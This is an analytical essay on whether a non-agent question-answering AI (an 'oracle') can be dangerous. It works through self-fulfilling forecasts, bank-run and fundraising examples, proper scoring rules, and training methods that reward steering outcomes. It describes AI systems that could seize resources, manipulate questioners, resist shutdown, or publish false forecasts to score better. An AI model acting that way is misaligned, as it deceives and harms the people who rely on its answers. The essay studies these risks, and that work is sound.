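# Can a question-answering AI that is not an agent be dangerous when asked about the future?

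## What a question-answering system is and why it was thought safe

A question-answerer is an AI system whose only output is answers to the questions people put to it. It sends no emails, moves no money and runs no machinery. Writers on AI safety usually speak of an "oracle", a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. (In computer science the word has another meaning: an imaginary black box that solves a given mathematical problem in one step.)

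The idea dates back to at least December 2005, when Michael Wilson described the oracle on a mailing list as Bostrom's preferred option. Wilson thought an oracle would be much easier to build than any of the designs the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed for an AI with humane goals, but he also called it "a tremendously dangerous thing to have around", especially if people asked it for plans. Bostrom replied in *Re: Passive AI* (2005) that "preferred" might be too strong because he had no settled opinion.

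A question-answering system was thought safe because it has no goals. The disasters that AI safety researchers worry about most involve an AI that seizes resources, deceives the people in charge of it or resists shutdown. An AI would do these things as a means to some goal, so a system without goals would have no reason to do them. A pocket calculator does nothing to stop you from switching it off halfway through a sum, and the same would be true of a calculator a billion times faster. In its strongest form, the proposal is therefore that builders can safely make the system as intelligent as possible and need not lock it in a sealed room, because intelligence without a goal does not push the world in any particular direction. People read the answers and decide what to do.

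Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, develop a detailed modern version of the proposal, called Scientist AI. It combines a model of the world, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They argue that such a system can understand goal-directed behaviour without having any of its own, much as a criminologist can study fraud without committing it. They suggest using it to help human scientists, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and assist research on how to build more capable AI safely. These uses matter because a question-answerer is easy to make harmless if it doesn't have to be useful. Arbital's *Oracle*, a short entry on a site about AI alignment, mentions a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory,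 which might well be safe but which nobody can see how to use to save the world.

### The terms, and why goals are the worry

The words in this debate overlap in ordinary speech, and much of the argument turns on keeping them apart.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have on the world | A salesperson who picks whatever words will close the sale |
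| Goal-directed behaviour | Favouring some states of the world over others and choosing outputs that bring them about | A driver who finds another way home when the road is closed |
| Question-answerer | A system whose only output is answers to the questions put to it | A librarian at an enquiry desk |
| Predictor | A system that gives probabilities for future observations or events | A weather service that gives a 70% chance of rain |
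| Adviser | A system that answers "what should we do?" by recommending a course of action | A doctor who recommends an operation |
| Tool | A system that computes and displays options but carries none of them out | A navigation app that shows three routes and leaves the driving to you |

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses "tool" in this sense. In 2012 he proposed that developers build AI this way.

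The definition of a question-answerer restricts what the system outputs, but not how it chooses that output. A librarian who gives readers misleading directions to keep them away from a favourite book is only answering questions, but is still an agent. So the claim that question-answerers are safe also requires that nothing inside the system selects answers based on the effects they will have.

Even a benign goal can give an AI system reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. A system whose goal is to eliminate malaria would be more likely to succeed if it had money, computers and political influence, and if nobody switched it off. The same is true of almost any other goal, so researchers call gaining resources and staying switched on "instrumental" goals, meaning sub-goals that serve many different final ones. Bengio and colleagues hold that self-preservation and power-seeking are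 likely to emerge whatever goal a capable agent starts with. They add that designers cannot count on picking a harmless goal, because it is very hard to write down everything one finds unacceptable, and because a system may learn in training a goal that matches the intended one only on the training examples. People who object to the results then become obstacles to the system's plan. The argument applies to capable systems that plan ahead, not to simple devices such as thermostats.

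### Muehlhauser's classification

In *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser sorted the existing proposals, drawing on an old draft by the researcher Daniel Dewey. Muehlhauser then headed the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI. He divided question-answerers into "True Oracle AIs", which have the goal of answering questions, and "Oracular non-AIs", which have no goals and amount to "very smart calculators". He called the second kind "non-AIs" because he counted only goal-seeking systems as AIs.

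Muehlhauser objects to question-answerers with goals on the grounds that answering is itself a way of acting on the world. A system whose goal is to answer as many questions correctly as possible could grab extra computers, trick people into asking easy questions, make the world simpler and so easier to predict, or create an artificial questioner that asks only trivial things. A designer can forbid each of these, but Muehlhauser thinks the list of prohibitions is practically endless, and he concludes that a safe goal of answering would have to contain a full specification of human values. He calls the problem "FAI-complete", where "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are compatible with human values. LessWrong's *Fai-Complete* defines a problem as FAI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI. On this view, building an oracle saves no work, since anyone able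 to build a safe one could build Friendly AI directly.

Instead of listing everything people care about, a designer might give the system the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) considers a version of this rule with an infinite penalty for any other effect. Every computation moves electrons, and a spinning hard drive shifts nearby matter by tiny distances, which chaotic physics can amplify into large differences later. The system therefore incurs the infinite penalty whatever it does, so the rule gives it no basis for choosing between options. To make the rule workable, the designer would have to specify which effects count, which again requires stating what people care about.

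Muehlhauser's conclusion is still stronger than his list supports. The list shows that patching a goal one loophole at a time is a poor method, but not that only a complete account of human values would work. A limit on the system's abilities or motives might close many loopholes at once. For example, a system that behaves well on its own computer but would be dangerous anywhere else is far from Friendly, yet it is safe as long as it stays on that computer. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined such controls at length in 2012 and, according to LessWrong, cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than unrestricted AI.

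Only the goal-free group matters for the strongest form of the proposal, and Muehlhauser found three kinds of system in it. An adviser takes in data about the world and computes an answer to "what ought we to do?". A predictor takes in data and gives a probability distribution over future data. A "Question-Answerer", a term he uses more narrowly than usual, takes in data and any question and computes the answer.

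Muehlhauser argues that a very powerful predictor will behave as though it had a goal, because its forecasts affect the world they describe and it will settle on self-fulfilling ones. He also argues that an adviser is FAI-complete, because working out what people ought to do takes a complete formal statement of human values, or a formal method for finding them, along with a full theory of how to choose means to ends. The all-purpose Question-Answerer faces the same problem, since somebody can always ask it what to do. If it can't solve that problem, Muehlhauser expects the courses of action it recommends to be unsafe. His overall verdict covers only "many" goal-free designs, and he allows that people may find safe uses for some.

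### Does finding an answer already take a goal?

Yudkowsky's main objection, made four years before Muehlhauser's post, is more fundamental. He argued that a capable system without goals is impossible. People who propose an oracle, he wrote, imagine that it can answer questions without striving for anything. When someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", it doesn't feel as if you wanted anything, because you don't notice everything your answer depended on. You looked at a watch that you had chosen and bought, you turned your head with a skill you learned as an infant, and a brain shaped by a long history of selection turned the sight of the dial into words.

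A superintelligent question-answerer would need a great deal of what Yudkowsky calls "optimization pressure", which he measures by how small a target a process can hit in a large space. The system has to plan what to learn, distil what it observes and pick a good answer from an enormous space of possible responses. Yudkowsky assumed that it would also have to rewrite its own code to become that capable. On his account, the goal of answering gives rise to sub-goals such as getting information and improving the code, and the argument about instrumental goals then applies. LessWrong's summary describes an extreme case, in which the system turns all the matter around it into computing hardware to answer one question more accurately. Yudkowsky argued that building an oracle that works the way its proposers picture it is a large technical problem that the proposal passes over, though he did not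 say it was impossible.

The reply is that searching hard for a true answer differs from choosing an answer for its effects. A program that looks for the prime factors of a hundred-digit number has to find them among more candidates than there are grains of sand on Earth, which is strong optimisation by Yudkowsky's measure. But it tests each candidate by arithmetic, without reference to what anyone does with the result. It prints the same factors whether the reader wants to check homework or break into a bank. The salesperson, by contrast, changes what they say as soon as the customer looks sceptical. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* uses the term "consequence-blindness" for selecting answers without regard to their effects, and treats several of the safety properties people want in an oracle as aspects of it.

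I find no flaw in this reply as far as it goes, but part of Yudkowsky's point survives it.

A system that decides for itself to gather new data, acquire hardware or rewrite code is choosing outputs for their effects on the world. A question-answerer that works on a fixed body of data with a fixed amount of computation makes no such decisions. The reply also works best for arithmetic, where nothing the reader does can change the facts. The correct answer to a question about next year's economy depends partly on how readers react to the answer, so a system may get it wrong unless it models the effects of its own output.

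### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers who want a question-answerer to seek only the truth need a training method that rewards nothing else. For probabilities, the standard tool is a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually believes, provided the forecast does not affect the event.

The quadratic rule is the simplest example. Write r for the probability that the forecaster reports, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is (r − x)², and lower is better. If the true chance of the event is p, the expected loss is

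p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no report can reduce it. The term (r − p)² is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%. A report of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. An overconfident report of 0.9 does better when it rains but much worse when it doesn't, and its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

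Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between r and x, then for an event with probability 0.6, a report of 0.6 would give an average loss of 0.48 and a report of 1 only 0.40, so a forecaster trained on that rule would learn to exaggerate.

The algebra holds p fixed while r varies. This is right for rain, which a forecast does not affect, but it can fail for elections, bank runs and wars, where publishing r may change p.

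### Three questions for any design

Muehlhauser's two claims and Yudkowsky's objection raise three questions about any question-answering system, from an idealised predictor to the Scientist AI.

Some forecasts can change the outcome they predict. A tide table has no effect on the tide, but a published forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure. When an answer can influence the outcome, it matters whether the system's design or training takes that influence into account, and which of several possible outcomes the forecast helps to bring about.

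A recommendation, unlike a bare probability, requires a view about what is good, which must come from the person asking, the developers, or the system's own guess at what people want. Choosing between these can be awkward even when every answer is true. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the case of an AI that advises the apparent defender in a conflict. If the advice is good enough to let the defender sabotage the attacker, the two have changed roles, and it is no longer clear which of them the AI should favour.

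Goal-directed behaviour might return through training, if training rewards answers for their effects, or through the search for an answer, if that search includes decisions about gathering data and computing power. It might also come from outside the system, when people or ordinary software carry out its recommendations and then ask the next question.

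## An ideal predictor whose forecasts are read

Muehlhauser found it surprising that an ideal predictor would behave as though it had a goal. It seems the least worrying of the goal-free systems in his classification, because it only applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, and doesn't even search through its possible outputs.

### The argument step by step

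The argument's ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no real computer could carry out in full. It considers every possible computer program, discards those that contradict the data so far, and averages the predictions of the rest, giving shorter programs more weight. Given enough data about the real world, nearly all the weight ends up on programs that model that world accurately.

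An accurate model of the world has to include the predictor and the people who question it and read its answers. Suppose someone asks for the probability of a bank failure. To predict whether the bank will fail, the model has to predict what depositors will do after reading that probability, so the right answer depends on how they react to it.

Muehlhauser writes that the predictor "selects" predictions that make themselves accurate, and concludes that it has "an implicit goal that the world ought to match its predictions". A predictor could meet such a goal by describing the world correctly, or by publishing a prediction that changes the world to match. Neither has to produce an outcome people want. Muehlhauser saw no clear general way to design a predictor without this problem, except by making it much less powerful.

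### A bank with three correct forecasts

Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 10% or less, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it has a 2% chance of failing. Above 10%, some depositors start to withdraw, and the chance of failure rises linearly with the forecast, reaching 99% at a forecast of 50%. It stays at 99% for any higher forecast.

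Write r for the published forecast and f(r) for the chance of failure once people have read it. Between forecasts of 10% and 50%,

f(r) = 0.02 + 2.425 × (r − 0.10),

where 2.425 is the rise of 0.97 divided by the distance of 0.40 over which it happens. A forecast is still correct after publication if f(r) = r, and a forecast with this property is a fixed point. A forecast of 5% is not one, because it leaves the chance of failure at 2%. A forecast of 30% is not one either, because it raises the chance to 50.5%. Three forecasts pass the test: 2%, 99%, and the solution of the equation above, which is about 16%.

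| Correct forecast | What depositors do | Expected quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Stay calm | 0.020 |
| About 16% | Some withdraw | 0.132 |
| 99% | Run on the bank | 0.010 |

The losses come from the quadratic rule, with f(r) in place of p. At a fixed point, only the term p(1 − p) remains, and it is smallest when the event is nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. The forecast of 99% has the lowest expected loss of all forecasts from 0 to 100%, so a system that picks the most accurate forecast will announce a 99% chance that the bank will collapse. Depositors then withdraw their money, the bank fails, and the forecast looks accurate to anyone who checks it afterwards.

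The bank fails because of a difference of one hundredth in the score. If its chance of failing in calm conditions were 0.5% instead of 2%, the calm forecast would have a loss of about 0.005, and the same system would announce 0.5% and the bank would probably survive. The system chooses the forecast that makes the outcome more certain, regardless of which outcome is better.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues give a similar example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The quadratic loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so scoring the AI on accuracy gives it no reason to choose the forecast that makes a run unlikely over the one that makes it likely. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty, because a reader can rely on a forecast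 only if it matches what will happen after its release. They add that honesty isn't all one might care about. They write that a superhuman system would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all, and failing that, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones.

### When a correct public forecast exists

Economists argued over this problem long before it came up for AI. Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to a public forecast and make it wrong. If the forecaster publishes a new forecast that allows for this reaction, people react to that one too, and so on without end.

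Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in the same year, answered that a correct public forecast can still exist. Grunberg and Modigliani considered the market for a typical commodity, and Simon considered polls that affect elections. According to Palacio-Vera's summary in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), a correct forecast exists if the quantity being forecast stays within bounds and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

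For a single probability, a graph is enough to prove that a correct forecast exists. The forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the resulting chance of the event runs from 0 to 1 up the side. A forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal, because the two numbers are equal there. The curve can't start below the diagonal, because no chance is less than 0, and it can't end above it, because no chance is more than 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used, extends this to forecasts made up of many numbers.

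Without continuity there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the central bank has promised a troubled bank an emergency loan if the published forecast puts its chance of failure above 30%. The bank has a 60% chance of failing without the loan and a 5% chance with it. Every forecast the predictor could publish is then wrong, because a forecast of 30% or less leaves the true chance at 60%, while a higher one triggers the loan and lowers the true chance to 5%.

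If the central bank instead lends gradually, so that the chance of failure falls in a straight line from 60% at a forecast of 25% to 5% at a forecast of 35%, there is no jump, and a forecast of about 30.4% is correct. But a forecaster who starts at 30% and repeatedly corrects the forecast won't find it. The corrections go to 32.5%, then to about 19%, and then alternate between 60% and 5% forever. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, accused Roger Buck of misreading their theorem to mean that the forecaster eventually accounts for the public's reaction if the corrections converge. The theorem doesn't need them to converge, because one can solve f(r) = r directly.

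To solve it, the forecaster must know the whole reaction curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

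Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids the continuity condition by making forecasts partly random. In the example of the sudden loan, a predictor could publish 30% five times out of eleven and 30.1% the other six times. Over many such cases, banks would fail about 30% of the time. A reader who treats the two numbers as the same would see a perfectly calibrated forecaster, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. But each bank's chance of failing would depend on a random difference of a tenth of a percentage point. Perdomo also shows how to learn such forecasts efficiently from repeated trials, which is not covered in the 1954 papers.

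These results don't determine which correct forecast to publish when there are several. The proof with the square guarantees at least one crossing, but the curve for the first bank crosses the diagonal three times. The number of crossings depends on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits, so a forecast of a jam tends to defeat itself. In the simplest case, their reaction curve is continuous and falls steadily, so it can cross the rising diagonal only once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so their curve rises and can cross several times. Palacio-Vera finds that in a group of trackers, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct unpublished one is not, because publication gives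 people a shared expectation to act on.

### From depending on an effect to selecting for it

In 2012, several commenters on Muehlhauser's post objected to the word "selects". They pointed out that Bayesian updating revises probabilities by a fixed formula and never compares possible answers to see which would turn out best. A designer could build a predictor that makes this comparison, but that is only one of many possible designs.

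They are right about the inference. A forecast can depend on its own effect even if nothing chose it for that effect. The first bank example shows how many ways a predictor can settle on a forecast once it takes the depositors' reaction into account.

| Rule for settling on a forecast | Published forecast | Chance that the bank then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all forecasts and take the one with the lowest expected loss | 99% | 99% |
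| Start from 5% and correct until the number stops moving | 2% | 2% |
| Start from 30% and correct until the number stops moving | 99% | 99% |
| Start from 30% and correct once | 50.5% | 99% |
| Take the lowest correct forecast | 2% | 2% |

A system that follows the lowest-loss rule is an agent, even if it seeks only accuracy, because it chooses its output for the sake of what will happen after publication. A system that starts from 30% and keeps correcting does not choose its output this way, though it publishes the same number. Their forecasts would differ if deposit insurance limited the chance of failure to 60% even in a full run, so that the curve rose from 2% at a forecast of 10% to 60% at a forecast of 50%. The outcome of a run would then be uncertain, with an expected loss of 0.24, so the lowest-loss system would switch its forecast to 2%, where the expected loss is lower. The correcting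 system would still start from 30% and climb to the top of the curve, now at 60%.

So a predictor can account for its influence without having the implicit goal that Muehlhauser described. This does little to help the original bank's depositors, because an unlucky starting point ruins them just as surely as a goal does.

Another commenter doubted that a predictor could model its own influence to unlimited depth. If it expects to answer A, it predicts B, so it should answer B. But if it expects to answer B, it predicts C, and at some point it must stop and use a cruder model of itself. This doubt has a precise basis for Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses are all programs that a computer can run. Solomonoff induction is not itself such a program, so none of its hypotheses contains an exact copy of the predictor. Muehlhauser named Solomonoff induction as his ideal, but his premise that the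 predictor's model of the world includes the predictor is false for it if taken literally.

Later theory shows that at least an ideal predictor can model itself without an infinite regress. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a predictor that consults what computer scientists call an oracle, an imaginary black box that can tell it what machines like itself would compute. This looks circular, because the box has to be right about a predictor whose computations depend on the box. Like the economists of 1954, the paper uses a fixed-point theorem, in this case an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's, to show that some box gives answers consistent with the predictor that uses it.

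A practical predictor would cut the regress short, but the number it settled on could still do harm. In the table, the predictor that starts from 30% and corrects once publishes 50.5%. Publishing that forecast makes the chance of failure 99%, so the forecast is badly wrong and the bank is almost certain to fail.

The dispute came up again in the discussion of a later post, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*. (A consequentialist here is a system that chooses actions by their consequences.) One reader objected that the standard way to build a predictor is to fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, and that nobody does it by trapping an agent in a box and telling it to make its predictions match reality. The reply was that the model that predicts best is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than systems that rely on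 rules of thumb. Muehlhauser derived the goal from what an accurate prediction is, whereas this reply rests on what a search for good predictors would find, which depends on what training rewards. Generality alone doesn't show that the best predictor would be a consequentialist, since a predictor can have a very general model of how depositors behave without using that model to choose what to tell them.

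### Reporting that there is no single answer

If accuracy doesn't single out one forecast, the predictor could say so. One of the commenters suggested that it answer "LOOPY" whenever its forecast would vary too much with the answer it gives. This seems much better than a confident announcement of collapse, but people also react to refusals. If a predictor gives a number for every bank in the country except one, the depositors of that bank will suspect it is in trouble. Refusing all questions about banks would reveal less, but then nobody could use the predictor to learn about banks. The same tradeoff applies to every other subject on which people act on forecasts, and those are largely the subjects on which people want forecasts.

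A less drastic option is to give a range. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) develops this option mathematically. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult a forecaster in order to act on what they learn. He worries about the rule that picks one correct answer out of several, because a capable system could learn to use that rule to influence what happens. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, while her investors wait to read the answer. Announcing 10% makes 10% correct, and announcing 90% makes 90% correct. The same is true of 80%, but only precariously. The founder's question gives no basis for choosing among these numbers, so a system that reports one of them is making a decision about her future on other grounds.

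Heitzig's system instead reports a set of probabilities. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, but the resulting probability must still lie in the set, and every value in the set must be able to arise this way. Several sets can meet these requirements, but by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, one of them lies inside all the others. The system always reports that smallest set, so it has no choice about which set to report.

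The smallest set always contains the baseline, Heitzig's term for the chance of the event if the system declines to answer. If answers must be intervals, and under some mild assumptions about how people react, the reported range runs from the baseline to the fixed point reached by starting there and correcting repeatedly. The bank example meets these assumptions if a published range never provokes a stronger or weaker reaction than the individual numbers in it would. In a calm month with a baseline of 5%, the system would report "2% to 5%". In a nervous month with a baseline of 20%, it would report "20% to 99%".

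The second report is honest, but it could still start a run. After depositors read it, the bank's chance of failure is somewhere between 26% and 99%. Heitzig's method removes the system's discretion, but it doesn't protect the bank from how depositors react to the range.

The designer also has to choose between two versions of the method. The first reports the smallest set, which can miss correct forecasts far from the baseline. In Heitzig's calculation for the startup, with a baseline of 40%, this set covers roughly 10% to 26% and some scattered higher values, but not 80% or 90%. A founder who reads it would not learn that success could have become likely. Heitzig therefore offers a second version that includes every correct single forecast. For the startup, this runs from 10% to 90%. For the bank, it would run from 2% to 99% in calm and nervous months alike, so depositors would learn almost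 nothing from it. Heitzig calls the choice "a real modelling decision", but at least people make it openly and in advance instead of leaving it to the system.

Computing any of these sets is also difficult in practice, because it requires knowing how people would react to forecasts the system never publishes, and the outcome can be observed only for the forecast it publishes. Heitzig lists this among the open problems.

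### What fills the gap

The 2012 argument still shows that the question "what is the chance that this bank fails?" can have more than one correct answer, but it doesn't show that every accurate predictor has a goal. An instruction to be accurate doesn't determine which correct answer the predictor gives. That depends on something else, such as a starting point or a designer's rule, which may lead to a bad choice even if nobody meant it to affect the choice. A rule that works for one question can also fail for the next. Choosing the lowest correct forecast spares the bank, but when the question is whether a vaccination campaign will succeed, the lowest correct forecast discourages people and keeps them at home.

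The possible damage depends on how much a forecast can affect events. A single probability gives a system few options, because the reaction curve limits what it can bring about. It can raise the bank's chance of failure from 2% to 99%, but it can't start a war if no bank forecast would lead readers to start one. Muehlhauser warned against underestimating what a superintelligence could do through such a narrow channel, and the warning applies more strongly to longer outputs. A system that predicts the full text of next month's newspapers has an enormous number of possible answers, and readers might react differently to each.

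The worst case in the literature comes from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, which raises the possibility that the most predictable worlds are ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a malign superintelligence, so that a system that optimised for predictability would push towards them. Accuracy alone does not supply any of the three conditions this would require: the system would have to select its forecasts for their effect on accuracy, some forecast it could publish would have to lead to such a world, and the system would have to be able to find that forecast.

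A bank run requires much less, only that enough depositors believe the forecast. Suppose that in the bank example only some depositors believe the predictor, and the extra risk created by a forecast shrinks in proportion. If fewer than about half believe it, the only correct forecast is 2%, and every starting point leads there. If more than half do, there is a second stable forecast, in which the bank is in serious trouble, and a carelessly chosen starting point can lead to it. The lowest-loss rule becomes dangerous only when about 99% of depositors believe the forecast, because below that level a run is less predictable than calm. A new predictor with no reputation may therefore start with only one correct forecast and gain a second as its record of accuracy persuades more depositors.

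## A forecaster trained to score well

Developers train real forecasters by giving a model many questions, scoring its answers against what happened, and adjusting its parameters to improve the score. If the forecasts affect events, a model can improve its score by predicting more accurately or by giving forecasts that make events easier to predict. Whether it learns to influence events in this way depends on how the training works.

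### Self-affecting forecasts in machine learning

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a general framework for self-affecting forecasts, which change the chance of the event they predict. The paper calls these forecasts "performative". A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), traces the word to the philosophical term "performative utterance", a remark such as "I promise" that does what it describes.

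The framework's first example is a lender that charges a higher interest rate when its model rates an applicant as likely to default. The higher rate makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data, but the retrained model changes lending again, and the data shift again. Predictions also affect outcomes in traffic, policing and share prices. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that this happens whenever a prediction concerns people, which is too broad, because a forecast has no effect if nobody acts on it.

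Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a good model. A model is "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is judged on the data that results from people reacting to it. A model is "performatively stable" if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that results from people reacting to the first one. For a single probability under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

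The two standards coincide when forecasts have no influence, but usually differ otherwise. Retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount) and a small change in the model changes the data only a little. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never produce a stable model.

### A false forecast with the best score

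Suppose a theatre is raising money for a new roof. Donors prefer appeals that look likely to succeed, so the chance that the theatre reaches its target is 30% plus half the published forecast, or f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r. The only fixed point is 60%. Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss is

(0.3 + 0.5r)(1 − r)² + (0.7 − 0.5r)r² = 0.3 − 0.1r.

The expected loss falls steadily as the forecast rises. It is 0.24 for an honest forecast of 60% and 0.20 for a forecast of 100%. A forecaster that picks the best-scoring forecast therefore announces that the appeal is certain to succeed. The announcement raises the true chance to 80%, so the forecast is 20 points too high.

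At 60%, the whole loss comes from the uncertainty of the event. At 100%, uncertainty contributes only 0.16, and the error adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The forecaster scores better at 100% because the event becomes more predictable, which outweighs the small penalty for being wrong. The best-scoring forecast for the bank was at least true, because exaggerating it could not make failure any more certain, but the one for the theatre is false, so readers can't rely on the number at all.

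A different scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, there is a reaction curve on which that forecast is the only fixed point but a different report scores better. The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true exactly. Even there, any strictly proper rule gives some forecasts a better expected score than others. If people become slightly less responsive, in such a way that only the chosen forecast is still correct, the scores barely change. A forecast that scored better than the chosen one therefore still does, even though it is now false.

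Such cases are also typical. If a smooth reaction curve is drawn at random from a broad class, the probability is zero that any forecast other than 0% or 100% is both correct and best-scoring. In the theatre example, raising the forecast from 60% to 61% raises the true chance to 60.5%, leaving an error of half a point. The penalty is the square of that error, 0.000025, while the uncertainty term falls by about 0.001. Close to a fixed point, a small exaggeration in the right direction therefore reduces the uncertainty term by more than it adds to the error penalty, unless the curve is flat there or the fixed point is exactly 50%.

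### How large the error gets

The size of the error depends on how strongly people react. The table keeps the fixed point at 60% and varies the slope. The slope is how many percentage points the true chance rises for each percentage point added to the forecast.

| Slope | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after publication | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 61.3% | 3.8 |
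| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 8 |

When a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is close to accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under the quadratic rule, its error is at most the slope (how far the true probability moves for each point the forecast moves) multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. With a slope of 0.1, the error is at most 5 percentage points. The error also shrinks when the influence is very strong, but only because the true probability then moves to match almost any forecast.

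The logarithmic rule, which is the basis of the usual training loss for language models, gives an infinite penalty when a forecast of 100% turns out wrong, so it never leads the theatre forecaster to announce 100%. The best report under that rule is about 82%, which makes the true chance about 71%, so the forecast is still about 11 points too high.

For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows an upper limit on the slope can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which the stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. One such rule would lower the theatre forecast to 62%, where the true chance would be 61%. But under that rule, a small misreport would lower the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Every rule that gives this guarantee has a similar imbalance. A model trained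 on one might learn very little about the events with low stakes, and nobody would want to pay a human forecaster this way. With more than two outcomes, no rule gives the guarantee.

Even for yes-or-no questions, a forecaster scored by these rules will favour either the highest or the lowest of several correct forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random linear reactions with five outcomes and computed the best-scoring forecast for each under the quadratic rule. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the forecast and the truth was 0.10, roughly the effect of moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was at least 0.138. The error depended more on how far the fixed point lay from an even split than on how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome. These forecasters maximised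 their scores perfectly, and nobody fitted the reactions to real readers, so the simulations give only a rough idea of how large errors could be in practice.

### Which training methods reward steering

So far the forecaster has compared all possible reports and picked the one with the best expected score. Ordinary supervised training doesn't make this comparison. The standard method, gradient descent, takes a forecast and the outcome that followed, computes which small change in the forecast would have reduced the loss if the outcome had stayed the same, and adjusts the model in that direction. When the theatre forecaster says 61%, appeals succeed 60.5% of the time, so the average adjustment pushes the forecast down, even though 61% scores better than 60%. The adjustments cancel out only at 60%.

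A method that tries out different forecasts and reinforces those that score well has the opposite effect. Over many appeals, the average loss is 0.235 for forecasts of 65% and 0.245 for forecasts of 55%, so the method moves towards 65%, and eventually to 100%. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, this happens with policy gradients, a common technique in reinforcement learning, and with methods that learn an expected score for each possible forecast. Two developers could therefore use the same scoring rule and both say that they train for accuracy, while one of them rewards the model for steering.

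Repeated retraining also leads to the fixed point. If the first model predicts a 100% chance of success, the theatre succeeds 80% of the time, so the next model predicts 80%. Later models predict 70%, 65% and 62.5%, approaching 60%.

In no-regret learning, the developer compares the forecaster's total score with what better forecasts would have earned on the same events. If a forecaster always says 100% and 80% of appeals then succeed, its average loss is 0.20. Forecasts of 80% would have had an average loss of 0.16 on the same appeals, so the forecaster's regret grows by an average of 0.04 per appeal. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that average regret goes to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. This works because the comparison holds the events fixed. If the developer instead counts how different forecasts would have changed the events,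 an honest 60% scores worse than 100%, and the learner moves towards 100%.

A prediction market divides the influence among many people. Oesterheld and colleagues model the market forecast as an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and score each trader on their own forecast. In a market on the theatre's appeal, a trader with 1% of the capital would misreport by at most a quarter of a point. But a trader with nearly all the capital has almost as much incentive to exaggerate as a lone forecaster.

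None of these methods selects a fixed point for being good. Retraining from a poor starting point still ruins the bank.

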